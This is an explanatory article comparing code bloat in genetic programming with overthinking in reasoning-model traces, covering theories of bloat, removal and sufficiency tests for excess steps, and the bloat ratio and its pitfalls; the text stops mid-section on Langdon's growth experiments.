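# How to tell useful growth from bloat in evolved programs and reasoning traces

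## Why evolved programs and reasoning traces grow longer

Genetic programming is a search method that evolves computer programs through selection, recombination and mutation. Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer a question. The two techniques work in almost entirely different ways, but the output of both tends to grow longer, and some of the added length contributes nothing to the result. Researchers call this useless growth bloat in genetic programming and overthinking in reasoning models. Added length can also be necessary, since a program may need more parts to solve its problem and a hard question may need a long derivation.

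### Genetic programming

Most genetic programming systems represent a program as a tree. In the tree for the formula x·x + x, the root is a plus sign. Its left branch is a multiplication sign with two leaves, x and x, and its right branch is a single leaf, x. The tree has five nodes, which the computer evaluates from the leaves upwards.

Suppose the task is to find a formula that fits five measured points, which lie on the curve x² + x + 1. A run starts with several hundred small random trees. The computer evaluates each tree at the five points and adds up its errors to get the tree's fitness, where lower is better. The tree x·x + x misses each point by 1, so it scores 5. Selection then picks the parents, for instance by drawing a few trees at random and keeping the best. Subtree crossover makes a child by replacing a random branch of one parent with a copy of a random branch from another.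 Mutation replaces a random branch with a newly generated one. The children form the next generation, and the cycle repeats, typically for ten to fifty generations.

Suppose crossover replaces the right-hand x with the branch x + 1. The child, x·x + (x + 1), has seven nodes, two more than its parent, and the added nodes reduce its error to zero. If a later crossover replaces the leaf 1 with the branch 1 + 0·x, the tree grows to eleven nodes but its output doesn't change.

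That last step fits the standard definition of bloat, which Poli and colleagues gave as "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness" (quoted in Lissovoi and Oliveto, *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming*, 2019). The definition compares size with fitness over the course of a run and does not mention which parts of a program are idle. Programs typically keep growing after their fitness on the training data has stopped improving, according to *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026).

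An idle branch such as 0·x is called an intron, a term that genetic programming took from genetics. Nordin and Banzhaf, in *Complexity Compression and Evolution*, use it for a block of code that does not affect the program's behaviour on any of the fitness cases, the inputs on which the system scores it. Their examples include a double negation, a branch that subtracts x from itself, and code behind a condition such as 2 < 1. The rest of the program is effective code. A program's absolute length counts all of its code, while its effective length leaves out the introns. Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, report that researchers who let their runs go on long enough found that the overwhelming majority of the code was ineffective.

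Introns and bloat overlap, but a program can be bloated without containing introns. The formula (x + 1)·(x + 1) − x also fits the five points perfectly. It has nine nodes, two more than necessary, and all of them affect the output.

Long programs use more memory, take longer to evaluate, and are harder to read. Code that never runs also slows the search, because mutating it cannot improve the program. Whether bloat makes programs generalise worse is less clear. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* treats bloat as enlarging the set of formulas the search effectively chooses from, which may raise the risk of fitting noise. Dabhi and Chaudhary (2012), in *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions*, cite work that found bloat and overfitting to be independent, so reducing bloat may not reduce overfitting.

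### Theories of bloat

One long-standing explanation is protection. Crossover mostly does damage: when Nordin and Banzhaf plotted its effect on fitness in an early generation of one experiment, the most common outcome was a much worse program and the next most common was no change. A program padded with introns offers crossover a smaller target. They put this into an approximate formula for the share of the population that copies of a program will hold in the next generation:

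next share ≈ current share × (f / average f) × (1 − c × d × E/A)

Here f is the program's fitness (higher is better), c is the probability of crossover, d is the probability that a crossover in effective code does harm, E is the effective length and A is the absolute length. With illustrative values of c = 0.9 and d = 0.8, the last factor is 0.28 for a program without introns. If the program doubles its length with introns, where crossover does no harm, the factor rises to 0.64, and more than twice as many working copies survive although the output has not changed. A shorter effective length also raises the factor, which led Nordin and Banzhaf to argue that evolution favours compact effective code even while total length grows.

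Soule and Foster (1998) added a different mechanism in *Removal Bias*. In the eleven-node tree above, crossover can replace the x under the zero with any branch and the output stays the same. The swap removes one node and inserts a branch that is usually larger. Inactive branches tend to be small and low in the tree, so harmless swaps add more nodes than they remove. Soule and Foster's experiments with two forms of non-destructive crossover supported protection and removal bias as distinct causes of growth, both present in at least two problems.

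A third account attributes growth to the number of possible programs at each length, not to introns. There are far more ways to write x² + x + 1 with eleven nodes than with seven. Once a run stops finding better programs, it can only keep finding new versions of equal fitness, and most of those are long. Langdon, Soule and colleagues (1999), in *The Evolution of Size and Shape*, tested the protection account, judged it incomplete, and proposed that bloat comes mainly from this distribution of fitness among possible programs. If they are right, any unbiased search over variable-length structures will generally bloat.

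Dignum and Poli developed an explanation called crossover bias in 2007. On average, subtree crossover removes as much code as it inserts, so repeated crossover doesn't change the mean program size, but it produces many very small programs and a few long ones. The very small programs can almost never solve the problem, so selection discards them. The programs chosen as parents are therefore larger than average, and the mean size gradually rises over generations.

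Sean Luke disputes the claim that introns cause growth. In *Code Growth is Not Caused by Introns* (2000), he prevented inviable code from propagating. Other researchers had linked this type of intron especially to tree growth, but the trees grew faster without it, not more slowly. Luke concluded that inviable code accumulates as a result of growth rather than causing it. His later paper, *Modification Point Depth and Genome Growth in Genetic Programming* (2003), proposes instead that a change far from the root is less likely to hurt the child, so the children that survive tend to come from deep changes. These changes remove small branches, and large parents have more deep places where they can occur.

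Luke's 2000 experiment deserves more weight than a correlation between introns and size, because Luke intervened on the supposed cause. But it has not settled the matter. Harries and Smith (1998), in *Code Growth, Explicitly Defined Introns and Alternative Selection Schemes*, had found that introns cause some growth but are not its only source, and *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025) still describes protection as a prominent theory. Several mechanisms probably operate at once, in proportions that depend on the system. A high share of introns in a program therefore does not show what made it grow, and blocking introns may not stop the growth.

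Selection on fitness matters in all of these accounts. Banzhaf and Bakurov report an early finding by Walter Tackett that average growth is proportional to selection pressure, and that bloat disappears when selection does not depend on fitness.

### Reasoning traces

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text before it. In a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1, the tokens before the final answer form the reasoning trace, where the model can break a problem into parts, try more than one approach and check its results. A longer trace uses more test-time compute, which is the computation a model does while answering. Making several attempts at the same question also uses more test-time compute. In general, more test-time compute gives more accurate answers.

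Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. The model writes several responses to a question, a program checks each final answer, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded kind of response more likely. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), the correctness part of the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With that part alone, a correct answer gets the same reward after 40 tokens as after 900. There is a proof that, under certain assumptions, rewards that don't depend on length favour long traces.

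Some of the growth is useful. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) models accuracy as rising with the length of the trace up to some point and staying roughly flat beyond it. Until that point, a model that learns to write more also becomes more accurate. After that, it is in the same situation as an evolving population that has stopped improving. Where the flat part begins depends on the task. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) tracked the length of thinking while training models to write long texts and found that it levelled off, because planning beyond a certain point added little and used up room in the model's context window. By contrast, the paper says that in mathematics the chain can expand "almost without limit", but it did not measure this.

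The theories of bloat in evolved programs apply only partly to reasoning traces. Protection, removal bias, crossover bias and modification depth all concern what happens when an operator replaces a piece of a program, and reinforcement learning does not splice traces together. The argument from numbers is more general, since there are also many more long ways than short ways to reach a correct answer in prose. But training adjusts a model's tendencies and does not move randomly among equally good texts, so the similarity is a reason to check traces for excess length, not proof that they contain it.

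Penalising length has caused similar problems in both fields. Genetic programmers often subtract a multiple of a program's size from its fitness, a method they call parsimony pressure. Dabhi and Chaudhary warn that if the multiple is too large, the run evolves extremely small, inaccurate programs. *Think Right* (2025) reports that simply favouring shorter responses during training sharply cut their length but also lowered accuracy. It instead used a softer length reward that a response can earn only if its final answer is correct. *To Think or Not to Think* uses a reward that penalises length on questions where short reasoning does better, encourages it where long reasoning does better, and drops the length term where there is no difference.

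### Overthinking

In the best-known example, from *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked several models "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" One reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote 901 tokens containing 13 separate solutions, all reaching 5. The first took 39 tokens. In later ones, the model counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction, set up simple equations, converted the numbers to binary and to Roman numerals, and checked whether modular arithmetic might change the result. On average, the reasoning models used about twenty times as many tokens as conventional models (1,953% more) to reach the same answer.

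Adding 2 and 3 is an extreme case, but Chen and colleagues saw a milder form of the pattern on ordinary mathematics problems. On competition questions graded from 1 to 5 in difficulty, QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 3.7 solutions per response at the two easiest levels and 3.0 at the two hardest. Total tokens still rose with difficulty, but responses to the easy questions were more repetitive. Chen and colleagues used examples like these to develop outcome efficiency, a metric based on the share of a response's tokens generated up to its first correct answer.

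Later models also keep reasoning after they reach their final answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) looked for the earliest step in each trace at which the model, if made to answer, gave the same answer it gave at the end. Across five reasoning models, between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that step. Some of these tokens may be useful, because a check that confirms the answer in one trace may catch an error in another, and there is no way to tell beforehand which it will do. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes behaviour that is harder to justify. Some models recognise early that a question lacks a necessary premise but then repeatedly express self-doubt, and some receive a correct answer, discard it and resume reasoning. The survey also reports too little reasoning on complex problems, sometimes in the same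 models that reason too long on simple ones.

### How a trace differs from a program

Users run an evolved program repeatedly on new inputs after evolution ends, so its idle code wastes computation every time. To check whether a branch is idle, anyone can delete it, run the shortened tree on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Sometimes algebra alone shows that a term such as 0·x contributes nothing. Programs also inherit length from their parents during evolution, including idle branches.

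A model writes a new reasoning trace for each question, and that trace inherits nothing from earlier ones. The model's tendency to write at length persists across questions, but a single trace is weak evidence of it. An investigator has to look at traces from many questions, and often from many attempts at the same question.

Parts also depend on one another differently in program trees and reasoning traces. In a tree, a node receives values only from the branches beneath it, so deleting 0·x doesn't change what any branch that didn't contain it computes. In a trace, every token influences the later ones. Deleting the fourth sentence of a finished trace doesn't remove its influence on the fifth, because the model had the fourth in its context when it wrote the fifth. If the model instead generates the rest of the trace again from the cut, it may follow an entirely different line of reasoning.

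*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) handles the problem by leaving the beginning of the trace untouched. It cuts a trace after each step in turn, has the model answer several times from what remains, and records the fraction of correct answers at each cut. The model has to answer several times because the same opening can lead to different answers. A program without random instructions always returns the same output for a given input, so one run per input shows whether deleting a branch changes the output. With a trace, the investigator must estimate the change from samples, and the estimate depends on how much of the later text the model was free to rewrite.

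## Deciding what counts as excess

Deleting a branch or a step shows whether anything changes, but the investigator first has to decide which changes matter. This requires a reference, because the same part can be excess under one reference and functional under another. Setting the reference involves five choices: what the length is supposed to achieve, whether a part has to be sufficient or necessary for that purpose, whether the judgment may use knowledge of the outcome, whether to count information or computation, and how close the result has to stay to the original.

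A small program and a short trace, both invented for illustration, show how the verdict changes. Suppose the five measured points on the curve x² + x + 1 lie at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and evolution has produced this program with fourteen nodes:

x·x + (max(x, |x|) + (1 + 0·x))

Here max returns the larger of two values and |x| is x without its sign. The program fits all five points. The trace answers the question "Compute 99² + 99 + 1 in your head", an example from Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Suppose a model writes three steps and then answers 9901:

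1. 99² = (100 − 1)² = 9801.
2. 9801 + 99 + 1 = 9901.
3. Check: 99² + 99 = 99 × 100 = 9900, and 9900 + 1 = 9901.

### What the length is for

The simplest reference is the program's output on its test cases. At the five points, max(x, |x|) equals x and 0·x equals zero, so the seven-node program x·x + (x + 1) gives the same outputs and half of the original is excess. Banzhaf and Bakurov use this kind of reference, treating two branches as equivalent if their outputs agree on the training data. On these five points, they would treat x and |x| as interchangeable.

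If the reference is the program's output on all inputs, the absolute value has to stay because it changes the result for negative x. The shortest version is x·x + (|x| + 1), with eight nodes. A third possible reference is performance on unseen data. If new points on the same curve include x = −2, the correct value there is 3 but the program returns 7. The absolute value is then harmful, and removing it improves the program.

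The last possibility is the survival of the program's descendants. If the protection theory is right, the idle branch 0·x may help them survive. *The Struggle for Existence* (Stevenson, 2023) tested the theory in an artificial ecosystem. Simulated agents forage on a grid, and each carries a program of up to 27 instructions, such as look left, move and reproduce. Agents die if they run out of resources, and those that reproduce pass on a copy of their program, sometimes with a mutation. Fitness is success in leaving copies, because nobody scores the programs.

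Agents could run only a few instructions per turn. In most settings, useless instructions took up some of that limit, and other programs outcompeted those that ran them. But in one setting, where reproduction was free and didn't depend on chance, all the successful agents died within their first turn. When the limit was two instructions per turn, nothing after the second instruction ever ran. At first the program XM (reproduce, then move) dominated the population. After 20,000 generations, longer programs that ran the same code had displaced it. The population stayed the same size, so the longer programs were not using the food supply any better.

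The longer programs' advantage came from the mutation rule. Each birth had a 1 in 30 chance of a single mutation at a random place in the program. Leaving insertions aside, a mutation in a program containing only X and M always hits one of them. In a program of twenty instructions, it hits one of them a tenth of the time, which lowers the risk per birth from 1 in 30 to 1 in 300. Stevenson then applied the mutation probability to each instruction separately, so the risk to X and M no longer depended on program length, and the longer programs lost their advantage.

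This is good evidence for protection because the effect disappeared when Stevenson removed the proposed mechanism. However, it comes from a representative run in an unusual setting, and the agents reproduced without crossover. Schlender and Alderliesten (2024) note in *Improving the efficiency of GP-GOMEA for higher-arity operators* that researchers still disagree about whether idle code helps or hampers evolution in general. Their system evolves trees inside a fixed-size template, which leaves some branches unused. Results generally improved when they let the search try these branches in place of active ones, so idle code can also serve as a store of alternatives.

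In the example program, 0·x may therefore be functional during the run but excess once a user has the finished program. Traces offer only a loose parallel. Step 3 adds nothing to the answer 9901, but a model trained on this trace may learn to check its work on other questions.

### Sufficient or necessary

Yu and colleagues define sufficiency for a whole chain of steps and necessity for a single step:

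sufficiency = P(the answer is right when the chain S is imposed | the original chain gave a wrong answer)

necessity = P(the answer is wrong when step t is corrupted and the later steps are rewritten | the original chain S gave the right answer)

A chain can be sufficient even if no single step in it is necessary. In the example trace, step 2 contains 9801 even without step 1, and steps 2 and 3 both contain the answer. Deleting any one step would probably leave the answer unchanged, but deleting all three would leave the model to do the sum unaided. The same is true of the program. On the five points, either x or |x| can replace max(x, |x|), so neither argument is necessary, but one has to stay.

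Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, applied both kinds of test to four reasoning models. To test sufficiency, they looked for the smallest number of opening steps, k*, after which the model answered correctly when forced to stop. A trace of N steps has a redundancy of 1 − k*/N. If the model in the example needs only the first two of its three steps, the redundancy is one third. To test necessity, they deleted one step at a time and checked whether the answer became wrong.

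The difference was large. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, DeepSeek-R1's traces had an average redundancy of 78%, meaning that the truncation test kept about a fifth of their steps. When Zhai and colleagues deleted steps one at a time, none of the 698 deletions changed the answer to a wrong one. If "not necessary" meant "excess", the traces would therefore be entirely useless. Even a fifth may be too many, because k* cannot be less than 1, so the test keeps the first step even when the model could have answered without a trace.

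*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) reports a more extreme case. On GSM8K, the model Kimi-K2.5 answered 2% of questions correctly without written reasoning and 96% with it, yet only about 1% of its steps were individually necessary. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the structure of the trace helps but its specific content does not. Their deletion test cannot establish that, because a trace that states each important result twice would produce the same figures.

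One way to separate repeated content from idle content is to damage the earlier steps as well. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) first change the numbers in one step slightly, leave the earlier steps intact, and measure how far the model's confidence in its original answer moves. This measures necessity. To measure sufficiency, they change the numbers in all the earlier steps and compare the model's confidence with and without the change to the step itself. Step 3 of the example would probably score low on necessity, because step 2 already gives 9901, but it could score high on sufficiency, because it works out the answer again from the original question. Zhao and colleagues found that the two scores disagreed in this way for many steps, so they average the sizes of both effects.

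### Hindsight or foresight

Step 3 found no error, so in hindsight the model could have skipped it. Whether the step was worth writing depends on how likely an error was beforehand.

*Rational metareasoning*, which Russell and Wefald introduced in 1991, is a framework for deciding whether more computation is worthwhile. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the outcome, given the agent's prior beliefs, minus the cost of the computation. If no available computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

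For example, suppose a correct answer scores 1, a check deducts 0.01, and the check finds and repairs every error. If 5% of first answers are wrong, the check adds 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 on average, so a model should always make it. A removal test would still label the check as excess in 95 traces out of 100. If only 0.5% of first answers are wrong, the check changes the score by −0.005 on average and isn't worth making. Whether a check is excess therefore depends on how often checks catch errors, which an investigator has to measure over many traces.

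Zhai and colleagues' redundancy can be measured only in hindsight, because they calculate it only for traces that ended correctly and need the correct answer to find k*. They also tested a stopping rule based on the finding, which ended DeepSeek-R1's traces as soon as two consecutive steps mentioned the same final number. On the competition problems of the MATH-500 benchmark, this cut the words by 68%, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5% because the model often restates an intermediate result before it finishes the calculation. This result rules out only one crude rule, but it shows that high redundancy does not guarantee that a stopping rule can remove the excess without losing accuracy.

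The same question applies to the absolute value in the example program. It had no effect on the five points, but its expected usefulness on other inputs depends on how likely negative inputs are and how the curve behaves there.

### Information or computation

A step can contribute the information in its text, or it can give the model more computation before it answers. Zhai and colleagues state that their measure captures "informational redundancy", not computational redundancy. They measure whether the model still needs a step to reach the correct answer, which they distinguish from whether it generated the step in vain.

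Tokens can add useful computation even when they carry no information for a reader. A language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token it reads or writes, and it can use the internal results when processing later tokens. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau and Merrill (2024) trained models to produce rows of meaningless dots in place of reasoning. With the dots, the models solved two hard algorithmic tasks that they could not solve when they answered immediately, so deleting the dots would have removed computation they needed. The models learned to use the dots only with specific, dense supervision.

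An early test on commercial models found no benefit from such filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that some later models do benefit without special training, citing experiments by Greenblatt. On questions that require a chain of three facts, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%. To find out what step 3 of the example contributes, an investigator could therefore test the model with the step deleted and again with it replaced by as many dots as it has tokens. If deletion lowers accuracy and replacement doesn't, the model was using the extra computation and not the words.

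The information in a trace also depends on which model reads it. Zhai and colleagues repeated their truncation test with GPT-4o mini answering from the same opening steps. On MATH-500, redundancy fell from 91% to 31% for Qwen3-30B-Thinking's traces, but only from 69% to 58% for DeepSeek-R1's. They attribute the larger gap to Qwen3's affinity with its own writing style. Qwen3 may also have been better than GPT-4o mini at finishing the problems by itself, which would produce a gap even if style made no difference.

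In a program tree, the extra computation spent on a branch such as 0·x cannot improve the result.

### Exact or approximate equivalence

So far the program's output has had to stay the same. If the user accepts an error of 1 at each point, the five-node program x·x + x is good enough, and the excess rises from seven nodes to nine.

Banzhaf and Bakurov measured the effect of this choice on trees evolved for five real-world regression problems. Under exact equivalence, which they defined as agreement to five decimal places, simplified trees were on average two to three times smaller than the originals, so half to two thirds of the code counted as excess. When they also merged branches with similar outputs, the trees became 10 to 20 times smaller, so 90% to 95% counted as excess.

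Some of that code was useful. The approximate trees had better average fitness, but the best trees got worse, and with the loosest tolerances their fitness barely improved during the run. In one example, the looser settings reduced a good solution to a single node, of little use as a formula. The tolerance therefore needs to be based on the accuracy the user requires. Banzhaf and Bakurov instead based theirs on the spread of differences between branches within each tree, which is convenient for comparing datasets but does not guarantee any particular accuracy.

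A trace also needs a tolerance if the investigator measures the model's confidence, not just its final answer. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, as nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps on the MATH benchmark did. For a smaller model on harder competition problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, so with a cut-off of 0.3, more than nine in ten would count as excess. If step 3 of the example raised the model's confidence in 9901 from 98% to 99%, it would be excess under a test of the final answer but might not be under a test of confidence with a small tolerance.

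### Why removal gives only a lower bound

Once the reference is fixed, the natural definition of excess is the program's length minus the length of the shortest program equivalent to it under that reference. But no general method can find that shortest program.

In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin calls a program "elegant" if no smaller program has the same output. No procedure can recognise every elegant program. If one existed, someone could use it to write a program that searches all possible programs for an elegant one longer than the searching program, then runs it and returns its output. The searching program would then have the same output as a longer, elegant program, which contradicts the definition of elegance. Chaitin uses a similar paradox to show that we cannot prove any particular large program elegant.

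The limit also applies to programs that take inputs. Teutsch and Zimand (2014) explain in *On approximate decidability of minimal programs* that no algorithm can find or recognise the shortest code for a function in any reasonable programming language.

A search can still find shorter programs. For a program with a single fixed output, *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) describes a search that runs all shorter candidates for a limited time, records the shortest that produces the output, and repeats with a longer limit. The recorded length eventually reaches the minimum, but there is no general way to tell when it has. For functions, *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* shows that the same kind of search can approach the length of the shortest *provably* equivalent program, but no algorithm converges on the true minimum.

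The shortest equivalent found so far therefore gives a lower bound on the excess. The bound can be loose if the investigator only deletes branches. For example, no branch of (x + 1)·(x + 1) − x can be deleted without changing the result, but rewriting the formula as x·x + x + 1 saves two nodes.

The theoretical limit does not always apply to small cases. A tree of additions and multiplications always finishes running, and a fixed set of constants allows only finitely many smaller trees. An investigator can try them all on five test points, although their number grows exponentially with tree size.

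The lower bound holds only if the investigator removes all the suspected parts together. In max(x, |x|), each argument can be removed on its own, so adding the two results would count both as excess. The tests must also match the reference, because agreement on five points does not establish agreement on all inputs.

Traces raise a practical problem instead, because there are far too many to try. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible traces of ten tokens. The shortest trace that leads to the right answer might also be the answer itself, "9901", which would make almost any reasoning excess. An investigator can avoid this by keeping only text that the model wrote before it first stated the answer, but must then decide whether a later check could have been worth the extra tokens.

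## Comparing program growth with fitness gain

Comparing a population's mean size with its mean fitness is a quicker first check than searching for a shorter equivalent of one program. A genetic programming system can log both figures in every generation. If size has grown much faster than fitness has improved, the run is probably bloating, and its programs are worth examining more closely.

### The bloat ratio

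The standard definition of bloat does not specify how to weigh growth against the return in fitness. Vanneschi, Castelli and Silva (2010), in *Measuring bloat, overfitting and functional complexity in genetic programming*, proposed a way to put a number on it. Their measure divides relative growth by relative improvement:

bloat(g) = [(S(g) − S(0)) / S(0)] / [(F(0) − F(g)) / F(0)]

Here S(g) is the mean number of nodes per program in generation g, F(g) is the mean fitness, and generation 0 is the initial random population. The formula is for fitness measured as an error, so a falling F is an improvement.

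Suppose the mean program size grows from 50 to 200 nodes while the mean error falls from 10 to 4. Relative growth is (200 − 50)/50 = 3.0 and relative improvement is (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6, so the ratio is 3.0/0.6 = 5. On average, the programs grow by 5% of their initial size for every 1% of the initial error removed.

If the run continues until the mean size is 400 nodes and the mean error is 3.9, the ratio becomes 7.0/0.61, or about 11.5. This understates the recent growth relative to improvement, because the denominator still includes the large early improvement. From the middle of the run to the end, size doubled from 200 to 400 nodes, a relative growth of 1.0, while error fell from 4 to 3.9, a relative improvement of 0.025. The ratio for that interval alone is 40. Calculating the ratio over successive intervals, as well as from the beginning, therefore helps show when a run started to bloat.

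No value of the ratio separates bloat from healthy growth, because error can fall by at most 100% while size can grow without limit. If a problem needs programs of 500 nodes and the initial population averages 50, a run that solves it perfectly with no wasted nodes still ends with a ratio of 9. The ratio is more useful for comparing runs on the same problem that start from similar populations.

An experiment in *neat Genetic Programming* (Trujillo, Muñoz and colleagues, 2016) shows why. The paper's method, neat-GP, controls bloat by grouping programs of similar size and shape and penalising those in crowded groups. It starts from trees three levels deep, with at most seven nodes, whereas the standard system used for comparison starts from trees up to six levels deep. On one benchmark, fitting the curve x⁴ + x³ + x² + x, the final populations averaged 21 nodes with neat-GP and 104 with the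 standard system (medians over 30 runs). If the initial averages were 7 and 35, both populations roughly tripled, and the formula would give them about the same relative growth even though the standard system's programs ended up five times as large.

### How the ratio misleads

The ratio is unstable when fitness barely changes. In the last interval of the example, an error of 3.99 instead of 3.9 would have raised the ratio from 40 to 400, and random variation between generations can easily change the error by that much. If the error doesn't change, the ratio is undefined.

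Negative values are harder to read, because growth and improvement can each have either sign:

| Mean size | Mean error | Ratio | Change in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 → 60 | 10 → 9 | 2 | Larger and more accurate |
| 50 → 60 | 10 → 11 | −2 | Larger and less accurate |
| 50 → 40 | 10 → 9 | −2 | Smaller and more accurate |
| 50 → 40 | 10 → 11 | 2 | Smaller and less accurate |

The best and worst of these outcomes both have a ratio of −2, so a report that gives the ratio should also give relative growth and relative improvement.

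The mean program size in a population can fall, especially early in a run. Langdon's *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming* describes an extreme case in which evolution found a high-scoring three-node program in generation 7 and never escaped it. After generation 35, about 90% of the population were copies of it. A temporary drop can hide later growth. If the mean size falls from 50 to 20 nodes and then climbs back to 50, the ratio since generation 0 is zero, although the programs have grown by 150% since their low point. Measuring from the generation with the smallest mean size avoids this problem.

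The ratio also depends on how the system expresses fitness. Multiplying every error by the same constant doesn't change it, but other changes of scale do. For example, if the mean error rate in a classification task falls from 10% to 4% while size grows from 50 to 200 nodes, the relative improvement is 0.6 and the ratio is 5. If fitness is measured as accuracy for the same programs, it rises from 90% to 96%, so the relative improvement is only 0.067 and the ratio is 45. Squaring the errors lowers the ratio instead. If every program's error falls from 10 to 4, its squared error falls from 100 to 16, and the ratio drops to about 3.6 for the same growth in size.

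A few extreme programs can distort the mean. Suppose 499 programs in the first generation have an error of 5 and one has an error of a million, perhaps because it divides by a number close to zero. The mean error is about 2,005. If every program later has an error of 4, the formula gives a 99.8% improvement, even though all but one of the programs improved by only 20%. Median error would be more robust for problems where this happens.

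Even an undistorted mean may be a poor guide to the size of the program that the user will keep. In the experiments by Trujillo and colleagues, standard genetic programming produced populations averaging 104 nodes on the benchmark above, but the best program typically had only 19. On a similar problem with an extra x⁵ term, they tested Flat-OE, a method that controls bloat by keeping an even spread of program sizes. Its populations averaged 90 nodes, against 98 for the standard system, but its best programs had 119 nodes, against 75. Flat-OE slightly reduced bloat as measured by the population mean, but a user who wanted a short formula would have been worse off with it. The population mean is the right measure of how much computation the search needs, since the computer has to evaluate every program, but the size of the best program matters more for the finished result.

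Size limits can also hide bloat when it is measured by the ratio. Many systems reject trees deeper than 17 levels. Using growth rates from earlier experiments, Langdon estimated that this limit would begin to affect a population around generation 12. In a test run, populations with and without the limit began to differ at about that point. Once the limit takes effect, a low ratio may only mean that the programs have no room to grow.

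Finally, fitness on the training data may improve even when performance on new data does not. If the training error in the first example falls from 10 to 4 but the test error falls only from 10 to 9, the ratio is 5 on the training data and 30 on the test data.

### Bloat, overfitting and functional complexity

A program overfits when it adapts to accidents in its training data, such as measurement noise, and so does worse on new data. Dabhi and Chaudhary point to evidence that eliminating bloat does not necessarily eliminate overfitting, as do Vanneschi and colleagues, who add that eliminating overfitting does not necessarily eliminate bloat. Excess length may therefore not fully explain overfitting, even though the best model under the minimum description length principle, as Vanneschi and colleagues summarise it, is the one that takes the least information to encode.

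Some kinds of excess have no effect on how well a program generalises. For example, deleting 0·x from a formula leaves its output the same on every input, so its error on new data stays the same too. Shortening a program can improve generalisation only if it also changes the function the program computes. Even a short formula can overfit if it happens to fit the noise.

Vanneschi and colleagues therefore defined separate measures of bloat, overfitting and functional complexity. Functional complexity describes how a program behaves, not how long it is. *Controlling Functional Complexity for Overfitting Avoidance in Genetic Programming* (Magessi, 2024) uses a version that approximates the function's curvature. For each input variable, the method sorts the fitness cases by that variable and calculates the slope of the program's output between neighbouring cases. The slopes are constant for a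 straight line but change sharply for a function that bends to reach every data point.

One simple way to score the curvature is to add up the changes in slope, ignoring their signs. At x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the function x² + x + 1 gives 1, 3, 7, 13 and 21. The slopes are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the three changes add up to 6. A program that exactly fit noisy measurements of 1, 4, 6, 14 and 20 would have slopes of 3, 2, 8 and 6, and would score 1 + 6 + 2 = 9. The padded fourteen-node program from the previous section has the same outputs at these points as the seven-node version, so it also scores 6, and functional complexity cannot detect its bloat. The bloat ratio cannot detect a function that follows the noise.

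Vanneschi and colleagues tried their three measures on a simple test function of two variables and two real-life regression problems with more variables. They called the results encouraging but also discussed the measures' drawbacks. Three problems are too few to show that the measures work in general, and later tests of functional complexity had mixed results. In *An Empirical Study of Functional Complexity as an Indicator of Overfitting*, Trujillo, Silva and colleagues compared a measure based on slopes with one based on the mathematical regularity of the function. Both were generally poor indicators of overfitting, although the second seemed useful in extreme cases. In *A Quantitative Study of Learning and Generalization in Genetic Programming*, Castelli, Manzoni and colleagues (2011) tested a new graph-based measure on three real-life regression problems. It correlated more strongly with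 performance on unseen data than an earlier complexity measure did.

Magessi went further and used curvature to guide the search. Two selection schemes favoured programs with both low error and low curvature, and both reduced overfitting on eight datasets compared with standard genetic programming. The main evidence was a smaller gap between test error and training error. That gap also narrows if a program gets worse on the training data without improving on the test data, so it needs to be read together with the test error. Magessi also stresses the balance between simplicity and accuracy. The result is compatible with the earlier study's negative findings, because a measure that ranks finished programs poorly may still help steer the search away from very irregular functions.

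In a diagnosis of bloat, a high ratio should not count as evidence of overfitting, or a low ratio as evidence that the program generalises. Test error measures generalisation more directly than any measure of size or shape.

### Growth after fitness stops improving

The ratio's denominator causes most trouble late in a run, when fitness has stopped improving but programs are still growing. Langdon predicted how fast they grow in this phase by extending the explanation that programs bloat because there are so many long ones. Once improvements become rare, the population also drifts towards the most common tree shapes, which are those of random trees. A random binary tree with N internal (non-leaf) nodes has an average depth of about 2√(πN), so its size increases with the square of its depth. Doubling the depth from 100 to 200 levels, for example, increases the total from about 1,600 nodes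 to about 6,400.

In earlier experiments, average tree depth grew by a roughly constant number of levels per generation. Given the relationship between size and depth, size is therefore predicted to grow eventually with the square of the number of generations. Growth over the first fifty generations was slower, with measured exponents between 1.2 and 1.5, but this is consistent with the theory because the square law holds only for large trees.

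To test the prediction, Langdon ran evolution ten times on each of two problems, for up to 600 generations and with a limit of one million nodes per program. The first problem was to fit the curve x⁴ − x² at ten points. The second was the 6-multiplexer, in which two of the six inputs together select one of the other four, and the program must output the selected input's value. Fitness on the multiplexer was the number of correct outputs over all 64 input combinations. In most generations, the best fitness did not improve.

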